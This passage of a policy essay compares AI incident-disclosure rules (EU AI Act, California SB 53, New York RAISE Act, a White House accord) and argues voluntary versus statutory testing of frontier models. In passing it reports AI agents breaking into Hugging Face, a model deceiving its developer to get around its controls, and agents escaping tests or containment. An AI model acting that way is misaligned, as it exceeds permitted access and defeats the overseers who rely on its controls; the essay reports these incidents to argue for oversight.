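Companies have different deadlines and face very different penalties:

| Rule | What a company must disclose | To whom | By when | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Information or access that the Commission demands | The Commission | The date in the demand | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
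| EU AI Act | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the code of practice, depending on the harm | The same |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework and reports on new models | The public | Framework kept up to date; report by the model's release | $1 million per violation |
| California SB 53 | "Critical safety incidents" | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger | $1 million per violation |
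| New York RAISE Act | Safety incidents | A new state office for AI | 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| White House accord | Findings of the internal team and the auditor | The company's own board committee | No date; first meeting intended by 31 January 2027 | None |

The American fines are very small for companies of this size. By the end of 2025, OpenAI's revenue was running at more than $20 billion a year, or about $1 million every 26 minutes. At that rate, a European fine of 3% of annual revenue would be more than $600 million. The state laws therefore have to work mainly through publicity and company lawyers' reluctance to sign false statements.

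The definitions in SB 53, the best-known American law on AI incidents, matter even more than its fines. The law counts a loss of control over a model as a critical safety incident if it causes death or bodily injury. OpenAI's agents injured nobody when they broke into Hugging Face. The law also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. It is debatable whether the message board fits that description, so the law may not have covered the best-known incident of 2026.

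The EU's code of practice would have covered it more easily, because the code calls for a report within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach involving a model, even if no one is hurt. But the code is voluntary and may not cover a model that a company uses only internally.

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits, which SB 53 does not. Two California bills from 2025 took different approaches to who could carry out audits. The original AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and meet standards of independence. An early version of SB 813 would have let the state approve private bodies to certify models, and given the developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. The first approach addresses the weakness in the White House accord, which is that a company picks and pays its own evaluator. The second encourages companies to seek audits, but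 also to look for lenient auditors.

The state laws may not last, because the White House has proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws and create no new regulator, according to a machine-written summary in AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026). Congress had not enacted the framework when AGORA collected the text in July. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing the duties they impose, the accord would be the main American check on these companies.

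### The channel with China

During President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington in late September, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents. An AI agent that escapes from a test in the United States can attack a server in China, and Chinese officials might mistake the attack for an American government operation. A quick explanation could prevent retaliation.

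But Washington can tell Beijing only what it knows. OpenAI documented the Medicare breach at least 29 days before telling Australia about it. If a company is equally slow to tell its own government, Washington will have nothing to pass on when the channel to Beijing is most needed. A domestic duty to report incidents quickly would make the channel much more useful, and Michael's voluntary system might too, if companies use it.

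Trump played down the agreement within days. "I didn't want to do anything, because we're leading," he said on 29 September. An incident channel is compatible with his enthusiasm for the race, since it doesn't require either country to slow down. But the channel depends on officials on both sides being willing to admit an embarrassing accident to a rival.

### The case for staying voluntary

The voluntary system's greatest advantage is speed. The accord had six signatures 17 days after Amodei's essay, while the European Commission could not enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models until two years after the Act entered into force. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* is mainly about how slowly political institutions move. A law written in early 2025 might have required tests that the models of 2026 would all have passed or all failed.

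The second advantage of a voluntary agreement is trust, which can lead companies to share more. In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic gave government testers access to internal tools and scores that no statute listed and that officials may not have known existed. A company facing fines would probably let its lawyers decide what to share, and lawyers tend to share only what the law requires.

The third advantage is in competition with China. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Trump describes AI as a race with China in which there is no "second place", and that the vice president has praised working with AI companies rather than regulating them. UK AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for open-weight models, which could disappear if American companies had to wait months for approval and Chinese ones did not.

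Companies shared information most readily when they wanted a safeguard improved, and less readily when it would embarrass them or help a competitor. OpenAI delayed its notice about Medicare, Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 from UK AISI before release, and readers of METR's report cannot see its best evidence. The most important admission about AI research in 2026, that Anthropic had met its own threshold for acceleration, came in a filing that securities law required.

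A voluntary system also does not reliably let officials act on a bad result. They can ask a company to fix or delay a model, and OpenAI changed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. But when Anthropic declined a request in June, officials turned to export controls. These worked within hours, but they did not require a technical assessment, and they would not work against a dangerous model whose developer employed and served only Americans.

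### The case for testing by law

Senators Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to Clayton and the president's technology adviser, Michael Kratsios, on 13 October. According to Johnson, they wanted CAISI, under its new name CAISSI, to lead in writing measurable standards for AI safety and security. The standards would cover the places where companies train and test models, including protection against agents escaping. CAISSI, the Energy Department and the national laboratories would run federal test sites, which would also check whether models evade containment or break rules on their own. Universities and qualified private companies could also run tests.

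The last proposal would give companies less control over who tests their systems. At present, a few groups that the companies choose do nearly all the outside testing. If a public body qualified evaluators and companies could not refuse them, an evaluator could write a harsh report without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

The companies have asked for legal requirements. OpenAI proposed mandatory testing by CAISI in June, and on 9 September it called for mandatory national safety rules, Reuters reported. Anthropic's Dario Amodei went further that June, calling for qualified third parties to test every frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. Under his proposal, a government agency could then block or withdraw a model that posed an unacceptable risk, much as the Federal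 Aviation Administration can ground an aircraft, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. Anthropic had backed SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315, but he no longer thought transparency laws were enough.

When AI companies support regulation, the details of their proposals are worth checking. Anthropic shared a draft bill with Congress, and the draft later leaked. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode criticised it for overriding significant parts of state law and setting an extremely high bar for the government to block a model, according to *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* by Zvi, a blogger who follows the company closely. Zvi doubted that the bill was clearly better than nothing. In November, Amodei published principles for legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). He presented the five main elements as a minimum and opposed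 broad preemption of state laws, according to Zvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*. The essay's position is better than the draft's, but a bill that Anthropic supported in public would be a better guide to the company's views than either.

Aviation suggests that legal requirements need not make companies less open. American airlines and manufacturers must meet binding safety rules, but pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially to a system that NASA runs, and they usually escape a penalty if the mistake was unintentional. The rules set a minimum standard, and the confidential system collects information that the rules would miss. An AI law could likewise fine companies for hiding a breach and protect those that promptly report a near-miss. Companies would need that protection because the FTC's chairman helps lead the task force that will receive their reports,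 and the FTC can investigate them.

A statute would be the best way to settle the second question, because it could specify what officials may do after a failed test and what evidence they need. It would not ensure that the tests were good. If every frontier model had to pass through an agency as small as CAISI, either models would be delayed or staff would approve them without proper testing. Congress would need to fund enough testers before making the tests compulsory.

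### Fear of political misuse

The objection with the most evidence behind it is that the officials who would run the tests could use their influence as a weapon, as Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute warned, according to Tom's Hardware. Anthropic's experience this year lends weight to his warning. The company received the export-control order while it was in conflict with the Pentagon, and a federal judge found that one of the Pentagon's two designations was retaliation, although an appeals court upheld the other.

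Courts are a slow remedy. The judge ruled six months after the Pentagon acted, and the best model in the world can fall to the second rank in less time. An official who wanted to punish a company wouldn't need to win in court, because a few weeks' delay before a competitor's launch or a sale of shares would be enough.

Anyone who takes this danger seriously has a good reason to oppose giving officials a general power to block models, but a weaker reason to prefer the present arrangement. Executive Order 14409 disclaims any licensing power, yet a company that refused an informal request lost both of its best models for at least two weeks. The order's threshold is classified, its framework is unpublished, and the task force answers directly to the president and his chief of staff. Michael, who is building the reporting system, works for the department that labelled Anthropic a supply-chain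 risk, so Anthropic's staff might reasonably hesitate to send him a description of the latest jailbreak of their models.

Fear of retaliation would reduce sharing under either system, so the protections against it matter more than what the system is called. A law could separate the agency that tests a model from the officials who decide what to do about it, and put civilians in charge of the testing. It could require a written technical reason for any order to withdraw a model, have the order expire after a short time unless a court extends it, and let the company appeal within days. Officials could still stop a dangerous release, but it would be harder for them to single out a company that had annoyed them, and easier for the company to prove it if they did. Anthropic asked for roughly these protections on the night it switched off Fable 5.

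Congress could begin with duties that give officials little opportunity for favouritism. It could require every large developer to report a breach within 72 hours, name its auditor and answer serious findings in writing. Officials would not have to judge which model is too dangerous to enforce these duties. A hostile official could abuse the power to block a release, so that power should come last, once an agency has the staff to use it well.
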